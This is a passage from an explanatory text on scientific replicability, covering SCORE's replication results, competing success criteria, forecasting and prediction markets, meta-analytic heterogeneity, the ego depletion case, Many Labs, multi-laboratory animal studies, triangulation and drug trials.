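One weakness of the 2015 project was that its replicators based their sample sizes on original effects that were probably inflated. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues used samples about five times as large as the originals in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments* (2018). They repeated 21 experiments published in *Nature* and *Science* between 2010 and 2015, following plans that the original authors had reviewed. Thirteen of the replications (62%) showed a significant effect in the original direction. By other criteria, the replication rate was between 57% and 67%. The effects were again about half their original size on average.

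The other eight findings did not replicate even with larger samples. But 21 studies are too few to give a precise success rate. A 95% interval around 62% runs from about 41% to 79%, so the true rate could be well below what the collaboration's critics hoped for or well above the collaboration's own result.

### SCORE's 274 claims

SCORE's replication study covered many more fields. Its organisers drew a random sample of 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. Research teams started replicating 198 and finished 164. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues report the results for 274 positive claims from these papers.

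Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) replicated by the usual criterion, which requires a significant result with the original pattern. Several papers contributed more than one claim, so the researchers also calculated a rate that gives every paper equal weight. A paper with two of its three claims replicated, for example, counted as two thirds of a success. By this measure, 80.8 of 164 papers replicated, or 49.3%, with a 95% interval from 43.8% to 54.7%. The rate for claims is higher because papers with several tested claims tended to do better.

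The replications found no significant effect for 40.4% of papers, again weighted, and a significant effect with an opposing pattern for another 9.7%. When an effect is zero, chance should produce a significant reversal in only about 2.5% of tests, so chance in the replications does not explain most of these reversals. Some effects may be reversed in a different population or period, or some of the statistical models may have understated the uncertainty.

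The median effect size fell from r = 0.25 to r = 0.10. In the walking experiment, this would be a drop from about 2.6 words to 1 word. Tyner and colleagues also express it as an 82.4% reduction in shared variance. Shared variance is the square of r, and it measures how much of the variation in one quantity the other accounts for. A typical effect went from explaining about 6% of the variation to about 1%.

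Half of the replications had at least a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. But the median sample was 545, and a study of that size has only about a 65% chance of detecting an effect as small as r = 0.10. Some of the failed replications may therefore have missed real effects that are much smaller than the original papers reported.

Success rates varied between disciplines:

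| Discipline | Papers | Replicated | Median r, original | Median r, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 13 | 63.1% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Political science | 15 | 52.0% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Sociology | 18 | 51.1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Psychology | 58 | 49.0% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Business | 36 | 47.2% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Economics | 24 | 42.5% | 0.28 | 0.13 |

These results don't reliably rank the fields. With so few papers in each, chance would easily produce differences this large (p = 0.76), and the fields at the two ends of the ranking had 13 and 24 papers. The more useful finding is that psychology, which has had most of the bad publicity, did about as well as neighbouring fields.

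Replications with new data and replications with existing records had similar success rates, at 47.8% and 51.4%, but the median effect fell more with new data (from 0.28 to 0.11) than with existing records (from 0.13 to 0.10). The original effects were smaller in the studies replicated with existing records, and some of the replication samples gave less power, so the smaller decline did not lead to many more significant results.

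### Why the SCORE figures need care

The papers began as a random sample, but teams repeated only those for which they had the money, expertise and interest. Psychology's share rose from 24% of the original sample to 35% of the completed replications, while political science's fell from 14% to 9%. Nobody knows which way this biased the success rate. Expensive studies might be more reliable because researchers plan them carefully, or less reliable because researchers can afford fewer participants.

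Tyner and colleagues also warn about regression to the mean, the counterpart of the winner's curse. They tested only positive claims, so new estimates would be lower on average even if the replicators did everything right. About nine in ten claims in SCORE's papers were significant, so the programme itself excluded relatively few results, and most of the selection had probably happened before publication. Selection at either stage would lower the new estimates, so the fall from 0.25 to 0.10 does not measure how many mistakes the original researchers made.

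The sample also ends in 2018, so SCORE cannot show whether newer papers do better. The Center for Open Science suggests they might, after a decade of reforms.

### Thirteen definitions of success

The 49.3% success rate counts a replication as successful when it is significant and shows the original pattern. Tyner and colleagues applied twelve other criteria to the same project, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. A hypothetical pair of studies shows how researchers can reach opposite verdicts from the same two results.

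Suppose a study of 100 people finds a correlation of 0.25, and a replication with 800 people finds 0.10. To calculate a 95% confidence interval for each, a statistician converts the correlation to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). She then adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and converts the two results back to correlations.

| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
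| Correlation, r | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| People, n | 100 | 800 |
| z | 0.255 | 0.100 |
| Standard error of z | 0.102 | 0.035 |
| 95% interval for r | 0.06 to 0.43 | 0.03 to 0.17 |
| p-value | 0.012 | 0.005 |

The replication is significant, and its estimate of 0.10 lies inside the original's interval. But the original estimate of 0.25 lies outside the replication's interval. Here is how the pair fares on seven of SCORE's criteria, with the share of papers that passed each one:

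| Criterion | A replication succeeds if | SCORE papers | Invented pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | The two studies combined give a significant effect in the original direction | 75% | Succeeds (combined r = 0.12) |
| Small telescopes | Its effect is not significantly smaller than one the original had a 33% chance of detecting | 69% | Narrowly succeeds |
| Prediction interval | Its estimate is within the range expected from the chance error in both studies | 51% | Succeeds |
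| Significance and pattern | It is significant and shows the original pattern | 49% | Succeeds |
| Original's interval | Its estimate is inside the original's 95% interval | 39% | Succeeds |
| Bayes factor | Its data favour an effect over no effect by more than 10 to 1 | 35% | Fails |
| Replication's interval | The original estimate is inside its 95% interval | 29% | Fails |

The other six criteria gave rates between 42% and 59%. One was the judgement of the replication teams or the project's coordinators, which almost always matched the significance test (a correlation of 0.98). Others tested whether the two effect sizes were close enough to count as equivalent, or whether the new data would persuade someone who initially doubted the original.

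Meta-analysis gives the highest replication rate because it includes the original study, and every original in the sample was positive. If the original result is strong enough, the combined result can be positive even when the replication found nothing. Tyner and colleagues think the method may be useful only where it is safe to assume that nobody has selected the results for publication.

The lowest rate comes from treating the original estimate as if it had no error. This gives researchers who want a successful replication an odd incentive to use small samples. If the replication in the invented pair had used 100 people instead of 800 and still found r = 0.10, its interval would have run from −0.10 to 0.29. That interval includes the original 0.25, so the replication would have counted as a success, even though it would have been much weaker and its result would not have been significant.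 Under both confidence-interval criteria, a replication also fails if it finds a much *larger* effect than the original, though few people would call that a refutation.

The significance criterion has the opposite problem, because it sets no minimum effect size. With enough participants, even r = 0.01 would pass. That may be enough for a theorist who wants to know whether walking affects memory at all, but a headteacher deciding whether to give up ten minutes of every lesson also needs to know how large the effect is. The replication's estimate and interval are more useful for that than any verdict of success or failure.

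A small part of the spread arises because some criteria need statistics that not every paper reported, so the researchers could apply them to as few as 66% of the papers. Even when two criteria covered the same papers, they often gave different results, with a median correlation of 0.51.

### Whether a forecast can replace a repeat

Replications cost money and take months or years, so researchers can't repeat every study. In *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed* (Association for Psychological Science, 2026), Brian Nosek, one of SCORE's leaders, explains that the programme aimed to find out whether researchers could create automated indicators of credibility. SCORE also collected forecasts from people in two ways.

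The Replication Markets team ran surveys and prediction markets. In such a market, an asset might pay $1 if the walking result replicates and nothing otherwise. A trader who puts the chance at 70% will buy at any price below 70 cents, so the price moves towards the traders' combined estimate. The repliCATS team used structured group discussion instead. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes one such procedure, in which participants investigate a claim, discuss it and estimate its chance of replicating, and the organisers then aggregate their estimates.

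Both teams made forecasts for a collection of 3,000 papers, but *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) had only 37 high-powered replications to check them against. The markets typically classified 73% of outcomes correctly and the groups 68%. The best-performing versions reached 76% and 78%, but these figures are inflated because picking the best of several methods after seeing the outcomes is another form of the winner's curse. With 37 outcomes, even the 73% has a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 85%.

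Accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. In the Open Science Collaboration's data, predicting that a study would replicate if its original p-value was below 0.001, and fail otherwise, would have been right about 72% of the time. Predicting failure every time would have been right 64% of the time. A fairer test is to pair a claim that replicated with one that did not and measure how often the forecasts rank them correctly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and both of SCORE's teams were right about 76% of the time. People can evidently tell stronger findings from weaker ones, though they make many mistakes.

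Automated systems did worse. Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*, evaluated three, including an artificial market in which programs did the trading. The teams had designed the systems to predict experts' judgements, and the systems matched the spread of those judgements modestly well, but they could not distinguish claims that replicated from those that did not. SCORE began in 2019, so this is weak evidence about what newer AI models could do. Mixing people and programs may help. Chakravorti and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, found that, with a few exceptions, hybrid markets did as well as or better than purely artificial ones.

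By a rough calculation, a forecast is much weaker evidence than a replication. If forecasters are right 73% of the time about both good and bad claims, a favourable forecast multiplies the odds that a claim will replicate by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. A successful replication with 80% power multiplies the odds that an effect is real by 16. These are odds of slightly different things, but the gap is large. Forecasters also have only the paper and what they already know. If the psychologist's sample was unlucky and nothing in her paper shows it, the only way to find out is to test new students.

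Forecasts are more promising as a way to decide which studies to repeat. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, tested whether a market could choose studies for replication. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* argues that a forecast may be all officials have in a crisis, when they must make policy decisions before anyone can run a new study. Both uses still require replications, because nobody can check the forecasters' accuracy without them.

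### Whether one check predicts another

*Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) compared reproducibility, robustness and replicability across SCORE. It found little support for using one check in place of another, as a journal would if it reran a paper's code instead of running a new experiment. The three correlations between the measures were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. The one between robustness and reproducibility is probably unreliable, because the programme chose which claims to test for robustness partly by whether they had been successfully reproduced.

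Even the highest of these correlations is modest. If half of all claims pass each of two checks and the correlation between the checks is 0.30, a claim that passes one has a 65% chance of passing the other, and a claim that fails one has a 35% chance. The median correlation with replication outcomes was 0.23 for human and machine forecasts and 0.08, ignoring sign, for other possible indicators of credibility.

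Replication and reproduction rates also fail to match across disciplines. Education had the highest estimated replication rate (63%) but the lowest reproduction rate (25%), while economics had the lowest replication rate (43%) and nearly the highest reproduction rate (70%). The intervals around these estimates are wide, but the mismatch is plausible because whether researchers kept usable data and code doesn't settle whether an effect will appear in new data.

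Noise probably explains some of the weak correlation. Each check usually gives a yes-or-no result from a single attempt or a handful of analysts, and two error-prone measures cannot correlate strongly even if the qualities they measure are closely related. More attempts per claim would show how much of the disagreement is real. For now, the only reliable way to find out whether the walking effect appears in new students is to recruit some and test them.

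## Testing across settings and combining the results

Even if the walking effect appears again in new students at the psychologist's university, a primary school teacher in another country would still want to know whether it holds for children and for material other than word lists. Researchers find out by testing the same claim in many settings and combining the results in a meta-analysis. A meta-analysis can estimate the average effect and its heterogeneity, which is how much the true effect varies between settings.

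### The average and the spread

Suppose 50 laboratories each test the walking effect on about 180 students and report a standardised difference, d. The simplest way to combine their results assumes that walking has the same effect everywhere and that the results differ only by chance. The random-effects model instead assumes that each setting has its own true effect, and that these effects follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ.

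One laboratory's estimate can then differ from μ for two reasons. The true effect in that setting may be above or below average (variance τ²), and the sample may be lucky or unlucky (variance s², where s is the standard error). The model gives each estimate the weight

w = 1 / (s² + τ²)

The pooled mean is the weighted average of the estimates, and its standard error is 1/√(sum of the weights). Statisticians estimate τ by comparing the scatter of the results with the scatter that chance alone would produce, and attributing the excess to real differences.

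The psychologist's study of 100 students has a standard error of 0.20, and a study of 1,600 students would have a standard error of 0.05. If τ were zero, the larger study would get 16 times the weight. If τ is 0.15, it gets only 2.5 times the weight, because even a perfect measurement covers only one setting. Small studies therefore have more influence in a random-effects model, which is a drawback if publication bias has inflated their results the most.

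Say the 50 laboratories give a mean of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.03, and τ is 0.15. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect is 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.03, or 0.14 to 0.26. In the walking experiment, that is a benefit of 0.7 to 1.3 words. But a headteacher wants to know about her own school, which is a new setting. For that she needs a prediction interval, which includes the variation between settings:

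0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.15² + 0.03²) = 0.20 ± 0.30

The true effect in her school could be anything from −0.10 to 0.50, or from half a word lost to two and a half words gained. Adding thousands more laboratories would pin down the average but leave this interval almost as wide, at −0.09 to 0.49. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* warns that people sometimes mistake the confidence interval for a measure of heterogeneity, and recommends also reporting the proportion of settings in which to expect a benefit or harm. Here walking would impair memory in about 9% of settings and add at least half a word in about 75%.

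These figures are based on a normal distribution, an assumption that *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* examines. If the true effect were 0.05 in half of all settings and 0.35 in the other half, the mean would still be 0.20 and τ would still be 0.15, but walking would never do harm. The estimate of τ is also uncertain, especially with few studies. The usual correction replaces 1.96 with a larger number (3.18 for five studies). *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* recommends giving a confidence interval for τ as well.

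Many published meta-analyses report heterogeneity as I², the percentage of the variation in results that comes from real differences rather than chance. I² depends heavily on the size of the studies. With τ at 0.15, I² is 36% if every laboratory tests 100 students and 90% if every laboratory tests 1,600, although the effect of walking varies just as much in both cases. *Interpreting Heterogeneity Beyond I² in Meta-Analysis* therefore advises against using fixed I² thresholds to make decisions. *Mindful Meta-Analysis* (2025), from the psychology blog Replicability-Index, gives four examples in which accounting for heterogeneity changes a conclusion based on the average effect.

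### Adding one trial at a time

Meta-analysis is most useful when individual studies are too small to settle a question. Suppose a drug reduces the share of heart attack patients who die from 12% to 10%. A trial with 1,000 patients has only about a 17% chance of detecting this difference. If eight teams each run such a trial, probably only one or two will find a significant benefit, and a reader who counts successes will conclude that the drug doesn't work. Pooling the eight trials raises the chance of detecting the benefit to about 82%.

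In a cumulative meta-analysis, researchers add trials in order of date and recalculate the combined result after each one. In 1992, Joseph Lau and colleagues did this retrospectively for streptokinase, a drug that dissolves the blood clots that cause heart attacks. They found that the combined trials had shown a significant reduction in deaths years before the two largest trials, GISSI-1 and ISIS-2, began. ISIS-2 alone enrolled more than 17,000 patients, and its results agreed with the earlier combined result.

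*Accumulating Research*, a review of cumulative meta-analyses, describes many cases in which patients in new trials may have kept receiving placebos after a meta-analysis could have shown that the treatment worked. It argues that some of those trials might have looked unjustified if the researchers had first combined the existing evidence.

Testing the running total after every trial also makes a false positive more likely. If a drug does nothing and researchers test the total at the 0.05 threshold after each of ten equally large trials, they have about a 19% chance of seeing a significant result at least once. Anyone using a cumulative meta-analysis to decide when to stop needs a stricter threshold.

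The streptokinase trials also show how researchers can explain heterogeneity instead of just measuring it. *The Streptokinase Therapy Complications and its Associated Risk Factors* gives the death rates in GISSI-1 according to how soon patients received the drug:

| Time to treatment | Deaths with streptokinase | Deaths without | Patients treated per death avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 hour | 8.2% | 15.4% | 14 |
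| Within 3 hours | 9.2% | 12.0% | 36 |
| 3 to 6 hours | 11.7% | 14.1% | 42 |

A hospital that knew only the average benefit would have less reason to hurry.

### Ego depletion

Pooling studies reduces the error from chance, but it cannot remove a bias that the studies share. Research on ego depletion is a clear example in psychology. The theory holds that self-control draws on a limited resource, so people who have just used self-control do worse on the next task that requires it. In a typical experiment, one group does a task that demands self-control while another does an easier version. Both groups then do a second task that demands self-control.

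A 2010 meta-analysis of ego depletion combined 198 tests from 83 studies and found a mean effect of d = 0.62. *Ego Depletion in Real-Time* gives the 95% interval as 0.57 to 0.67, well above zero. But when Carter and McCullough reanalysed the data and corrected for publication bias, they could not distinguish the effect from zero.

Martin Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis, two of the researchers behind the 2010 meta-analysis, then organised a test with 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) reports an effect of d = 0.04, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Defenders of the theory objected to the task. In the classic version, participants cross out every letter "e" in a text until this becomes a habit, then receive complicated rules that force them to override it. In a commentary on the replication, Dang (2016) pointed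 out that the laboratories had kept the complicated rules but left out the habit-building stage.

In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) answered this kind of objection by asking experts on depletion to propose the tasks. Twenty laboratories used a letter-crossing task that included the habit-building stage and then measured how long people persisted with unsolvable puzzles. Another 16 had participants write a story, with or without difficult instructions, and then answer questions that required careful thought. Across all 3,531 participants, the effect was d = 0.06 and not significant. The data were four times as likely if there was no effect as under a prior expectation centred on d = 0.30.

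Some analyses did find a small effect. Vohs and colleagues excluded 30% of the participants under rules they had set in advance. When they included everyone, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. A third project with 12 laboratories, *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020), used different tasks and found a significant effect of 0.10, which rose to 0.16 without participants who might have been answering at random. In *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, Englert and Bertrams (2021) argue that the study by Vohs and colleagues does not settle whether ego depletion exists.

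A small effect may well exist, but detecting an effect of 0.10 with 80% power would require about 1,570 people in each group, far more than an ordinary laboratory study recruits. If the tasks in the multi-laboratory studies were too weak to deplete anyone, the estimate of 0.62 is also in doubt, because Vohs and colleagues chose tasks that were common in the published literature.

Selective publication can produce a precise average that is wrong. Suppose depletion does not exist, each study has 100 participants, and journals publish only significant results in the expected direction. The published effects will average 0.47. A meta-analysis of 50 such studies will report a 95% interval of about 0.41 to 0.52, and the results will look very consistent, because nearly all of them lie just above the significance threshold. Getting those 50 by chance alone would take about 2,000 studies, but p-hacking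 would greatly reduce that number.

If researchers apply a milder filter and discard only the results that point the wrong way, the average is still 0.16. Replicability-Index's *Why Most Meta-Analyses (in Psychology) Could Be False* (2026) explains that the usual model assumes that no results are missing. Given only the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero, the model fits a complete bell curve centred above zero.

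### Published literature against new multi-laboratory studies

Ego depletion could have been an unusually bad case, so Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, in *Comparing Meta-Analyses and Pre-Registered Multiple Labs Replication Projects* (2020), looked for every topic in psychology that had both a meta-analysis and a preregistered multi-laboratory replication, and found 15. On average, the effect in the meta-analysis was about three times as large as in the replication. Several statistical corrections for publication bias reduced the gap but left the meta-analyses with considerably larger effects, so Kvarven and colleagues concluded that the corrections do not work well enough.

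Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, objected that this conclusion is circular, because the corrections have failed only if publication bias caused the whole gap. They also found that topics with larger effects in the meta-analyses tended to have larger effects in the replications (r = 0.72), so the published literature did contain some information about which effects were larger.

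To find out how much publication bias could explain, Lewis and colleagues considered a worst case. They excluded every significant result in the expected direction and pooled the rest, reasoning that bias in favour of significant results could not have got the remaining studies published. For the 13 topics where they could do this, the average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17, but in 62% of them the effect was still larger than in the replication.

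They suggest that some of the remaining gap is real. One of the 15 topics is the claim that imagining a friendly conversation with a member of another group makes people more willing to meet such people. In the original study, non-Muslim British students imagined meeting a British Muslim. In the multi-laboratory replication, 34 of 35 sites also used Muslims as the other group, although the sites were in nine countries where attitudes to Muslims probably differ. The researchers behind the studies in the meta-analysis had chosen groups that suited their own societies.

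Small details of procedure can also affect results more than expected. When Lewis and her colleague Michael Frank repeated an experiment on how people learn categories, they first found an effect of 0.17, compared with 1.49 in the original. Over four more attempts, they matched the original more closely in minor details, such as how varied the example pictures were, and the final attempt found an effect of 0.71.

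However, the worst-case analysis does not rule out bias as the main cause, because it assumes that journals and authors care only whether a result is significant. If a result with p = 0.06 is easier to publish than one with p = 0.60, or if researchers have tried several analyses and reported the best one, even the non-significant published estimates will be too large. For someone who needs an estimate now, a large preregistered study whose procedure suits the setting is a safer guide than the average of a literature not protected from selection.

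### Whether people and places make the difference

Researchers often explain a failed replication by pointing to differences between the original participants and the new ones. The Many Labs projects tested this explanation by giving the same materials to many samples. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 of them American and 11 from other countries. Participants did all the studies on a computer in a single short session.

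Ten of the effects replicated consistently, one received weak support and two failed. Differences between the effects accounted for about 75% of the variation in the results, and differences between the samples accounted for about 0.5%. Whether people took part online or in a laboratory, in the United States or elsewhere, made little difference.

One of the two findings that failed to replicate was that seeing an American flag makes Americans more conservative. If the flag influenced some groups and not others, at least a few of the samples should have shown the effect. Only one sample gave a significant result, and it was in the opposite direction.

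Real variation between samples appeared mostly among the largest effects. In one study, people guessed quantities such as the distance from San Francisco to New York after seeing a number that was far too high or too low, and their guesses moved towards that number. The effect was strong in every sample, but its size differed, perhaps because some people already knew roughly how far apart the cities are.

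*Many Labs 2* (2018) extended the test to 28 findings and 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen findings (54%) replicated, and the median effect fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15. Eleven effects varied significantly between samples, but τ exceeded 0.20 for only one and was around 0.10 for eight others. Exploratory comparisons showed little difference between Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies and other societies. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues examined 68 meta-analyses from 13 such projects and also found little heterogeneity in most of them, though larger effects tended to vary more.

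A τ of 0.10 is small relative to an effect of 0.60 but not to one of 0.15, where it would give a prediction interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.35. In practice, effects near zero hardly varied. This makes it hard to attribute most failed replications to the choice of participants, as Gilbert and colleagues did in their dispute with the Open Science Collaboration.

### Populations, designs and analyses

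The Many Labs teams kept the procedure fixed, so they could not learn how much the results depended on it. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, collected projects in which researchers changed only the population, only the study design or only the analysis. They compared these three kinds of variation on a common scale, using a factor H. An H of 2 means that the real uncertainty about a claim is twice the standard error reported by a single study.

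| What researchers varied | Estimates (papers) | Median H | Range of H | Median τ, in units of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 70 (13) | 1.08 | 1.00–3.91 | 0.06 |
| Design | 11 (2) | 3.36 | 1.92–10.44 | 0.23 |
| Analysis | 5 (3) | 4.08 | 1.72–12.69 | Not available |

In one of the design projects, researchers tested whether competition makes people behave less morally. They collected 45 experimental designs and randomly assigned participants to them. The participants all came from the same population, so differences in the results beyond chance had to come from the designs.

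H, like I², grows with the size of the studies, so the higher H for designs than for populations could partly reflect larger samples in the design projects. But τ does not grow with study size, and it was also almost four times as large for designs as for populations.

If H is about 2, a single study is weak support for a general claim. Holzmeister and colleagues consider a hypothesis with a prior probability of 30%, for which a study with 90% power finds a significant result. If the effect doesn't vary, the result raises the probability that the hypothesis is true to 88.5%. With an H of 2, the probability that it holds on average across designs, populations and analyses is only 49.2%. The psychologist's 95% interval for the walking effect would widen from 0.02–3.98 words to about −2 to 6.

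These estimates are rough. The figures for designs come from only two papers and those for analyses from three. The highest value for analyses, 12.69, comes from the football referee project and falls to 2.72 without two outliers. The population figures are limited because most of the samples were university students in Western countries. *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations* (Krefeld-Schwalb and Hua, 2025) argues that any estimate of variation between populations depends on which populations researchers include. Holzmeister and colleagues had already acknowledged that their low figure might not hold for more varied groups. The Many Labs results are therefore good evidence that a finding from students in Ohio will hold for students in Padua, but much weaker evidence that it will hold for farmers in Malawi.

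### One word list, thousands of students

The psychologist Tal Yarkoni had followed the Many Labs projects from the start. In *what we can and cant learn from the many labs replication project* (2013), he described how warmly psychologists had received the first one. In *The Generalizability Crisis*, first circulated in 2019, he used the problem of designs to argue that psychologists' verbal claims are usually far broader than their statistics can support.

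A psychologist who claims that walking improves memory is talking about memory in general. Her statistical test treats the students in her experiment as a sample from a larger population, so the standard error allows for the possibility that other students would respond differently. But the standard error doesn't allow for the possibility that the result would change with a different word list, room or assistant, or with a walk longer or shorter than ten minutes.

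Testing more people with the same materials does not show whether an effect holds for other materials. Suppose 36 laboratories test 3,600 students with one word list and find an effect of 0.20. The usual 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.27. If the effect varies between word lists with a standard deviation of 0.15, the interval for word lists in general runs from −0.10 to 0.50. Dividing the same students among 20 lists would narrow it to between 0.11 and 0.29. Yarkoni recommended that psychologists vary their materials, include the variation in their models, or make much narrower claims.

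Daniël Lakens and two co-authors replied in *There Is No Generalizability Crisis* that nobody can define the full set of possible memory tests, so nobody can sample from it as Yarkoni's approach requires. They also thought such sampling was unnecessary, because a researcher can propose a broad claim as a conjecture and others can refute it by finding a test where it fails.

The reply reasonably describes how theories develop, and a theorist may be happy to wait for refutations. But it is less useful to the headteacher, who has to decide this year whether a result from one word list applies to chemistry lessons. The large design effects that Holzmeister and colleagues found suggest that she should hesitate. Holzmeister and colleagues propose large preregistered studies in which several teams each contribute a design and an analysis, and the organisers randomly assign participants to the designs.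 Such a study would estimate both the average effect and its spread, and publication bias could not distort these estimates because they would not be drawn from published literature.

### Why two animal laboratories can beat one

Researchers who test drugs on animals have traditionally tried to eliminate variation. They use genetically similar mice of the same age in identical cages, because uniform animals make a treatment effect easier to detect. But noise, smells, gut bacteria and staff differ between laboratories, so the same treatment can affect animals differently. A highly standardised experiment may therefore produce a precise result that is correct only for the laboratory where it was run.

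Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, estimated how much this matters using 50 published studies in which researchers cooled rats or mice after a stroke. Cooling reduced the damaged area of the brain by 47.8% on average. They simulated 100,000 experiments with 24 animals each, drawing the animals either from one original study or in equal numbers from several.

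| Laboratories sharing the 24 animals | 95% interval contains the average effect | Experiment misses the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% |
| 3 | 83% | 13% |
| 4 | 87% | 13% |

An interval that should include the average effect across laboratories 95% of the time did so less than half the time when all the animals came from one laboratory. Using more animals in that laboratory made the interval even less likely to include the average, because it narrowed around the local effect. Adding a second laboratory brought the largest improvement and required no extra animals. Voelkl and colleagues found the same pattern for 12 other treatments for stroke, heart attack and breast cancer.

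When the simulated experiment had only 12 animals in total, splitting it among three laboratories instead of using one raised the chance of missing the effect from 30% to 36%. The simulation also treated the average effect in the published studies as the true effect, although publication bias may have inflated that average. The original studies differed in species, strain and procedure as well as location, so using two laboratories that follow the same protocol might help less than the simulation suggests.

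A cheaper solution would be to create the variation within one laboratory. *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior* describes a test of this idea in six laboratories, each using 64 mice from two strains. Varying the animals' ages and the contents of their cages tended to make the results more consistent between laboratories, but not enough to offset the large differences between them. Researchers apparently have to vary the factors that differ between laboratories, and they don't always know what those are.

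### Triangulation

Testing in more settings helps less if every test relies on the same kind of evidence. In triangulation, researchers test one claim with methods that are likely to go wrong in different ways. The philosopher Hans Radder, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of finding the same boiling point for a liquid with different kinds of thermometer. As in the earlier calculation about biased studies, a second success counts for more when the second test's likely errors are unrelated to those of the first.

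Jean Perrin's work on Avogadro's number, which Isaac used in his defence of realism, is the classic case. In one method, Perrin counted tiny grains of resin at different heights in a drop of water. The grains thin out with height, as the air does above the Earth, and the rate depends on Avogadro's number, N:

N = RT ln(n₁/n₂) / (mgh)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of grains at two levels a height h apart, m is the mass of a grain minus the mass of the water it displaces, g is the acceleration due to gravity, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. If Perrin had overestimated m by 10%, his value of N would have been about 9% too low, however many grains he counted.

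That mistake could not have affected a value of N that came from the decay of radium or the blue of the sky. In his 1913 book *Les Atomes*, Perrin listed more than a dozen estimates from such different sources, all between about 6.0 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³. None of the methods was very accurate on its own, so the evidence for the number was their agreement.

Triangulation can also undermine a claim that has replicated many times. HDL cholesterol became known as "good" cholesterol because study after study found that people with more of it had fewer heart attacks. But these people also tend to exercise more, weigh less and have lower levels of harmful fats in their blood. The observational studies all had the same difficulty separating the effect of HDL from the effects of these other advantages, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

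Genetic studies avoid most of this problem because people inherit their genes before they form habits. In 2012 Benjamin Voight and colleagues studied a genetic variant that raises HDL without much effect on other blood fats. If HDL itself protected the heart, carriers should have had fewer heart attacks, but they did not. A genetic study can mislead if the variant affects the heart in some other way, a different weakness from that of the observational studies.

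Clinical trials can also mislead, because a drug may have side effects or patients may not take it for long enough. The drug torcetrapib raised HDL substantially, but its main trial stopped early because more patients died with it than without it. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, so this trial alone could not show that raising HDL was useless. But large trials of niacin and dalcetrapib, which raise HDL in other ways or to a different degree, found no benefit either. A later drug, anacetrapib, modestly reduced heart attacks, though researchers mostly credit its effect on LDL, the harmful kind of cholesterol. A low HDL level still helps doctors identify patients at higher risk, but they no longer have good reason to expect that raising it will protect those patients.

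## How medicine decides that a treatment works

Many drugs besides those that raised HDL have looked promising and then failed in large trials. Researchers first test a drug on cells and animals, then give it to small groups of people to check its safety and find a dose (phases 1 and 2). Finally, they run one or more large trials, known as phase 3 or pivotal trials, to see whether patients do better. About 12% of drugs that enter clinical trials win approval, according to a statement by the investors' coalition Incubate printed in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2026).

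### Laboratory findings

In 2012 Glenn Begley and Lee Ellis reported in *Nature* that scientists at the drug company Amgen had spent about ten years trying to confirm 53 "landmark" papers, mostly on cancer, before building drug programmes on them. They confirmed the findings of six, or 11%. When they could not reproduce a result, they tried to contact the original researchers, exchange materials and repeat the experiment under their direction. For the six confirmed findings, the original researchers had paid close attention to controls and to their own possible bias. For the others, the people analysing the data often knew which samples had received the treatment.

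Begley and Ellis did not name the papers, so outsiders cannot check the count. They withheld the names partly because Amgen had signed confidentiality agreements with some of the original laboratories. They had also deliberately chosen papers that reported something new, and surprising claims have a lower prior probability than routine ones.

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which worked in the open, planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers published between 2010 and 2012. It finished 50 experiments from 23 papers. None of the 193 experiments had been described in enough detail to write a protocol without asking the original researchers, and in about a third of cases those researchers gave no useful help or did not reply. In the project's results, published in 2021, the median size of the positive effects was 85% smaller than in the original papers. The team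 also applied five yes-or-no criteria for success. Of 97 positive effects, 39 (40%) met at least three of the criteria, compared with 12 of 15 null results. The higher rate for null results does not necessarily mean they were more reliable, because two experiments that are both too small to detect an effect will usually both find nothing.

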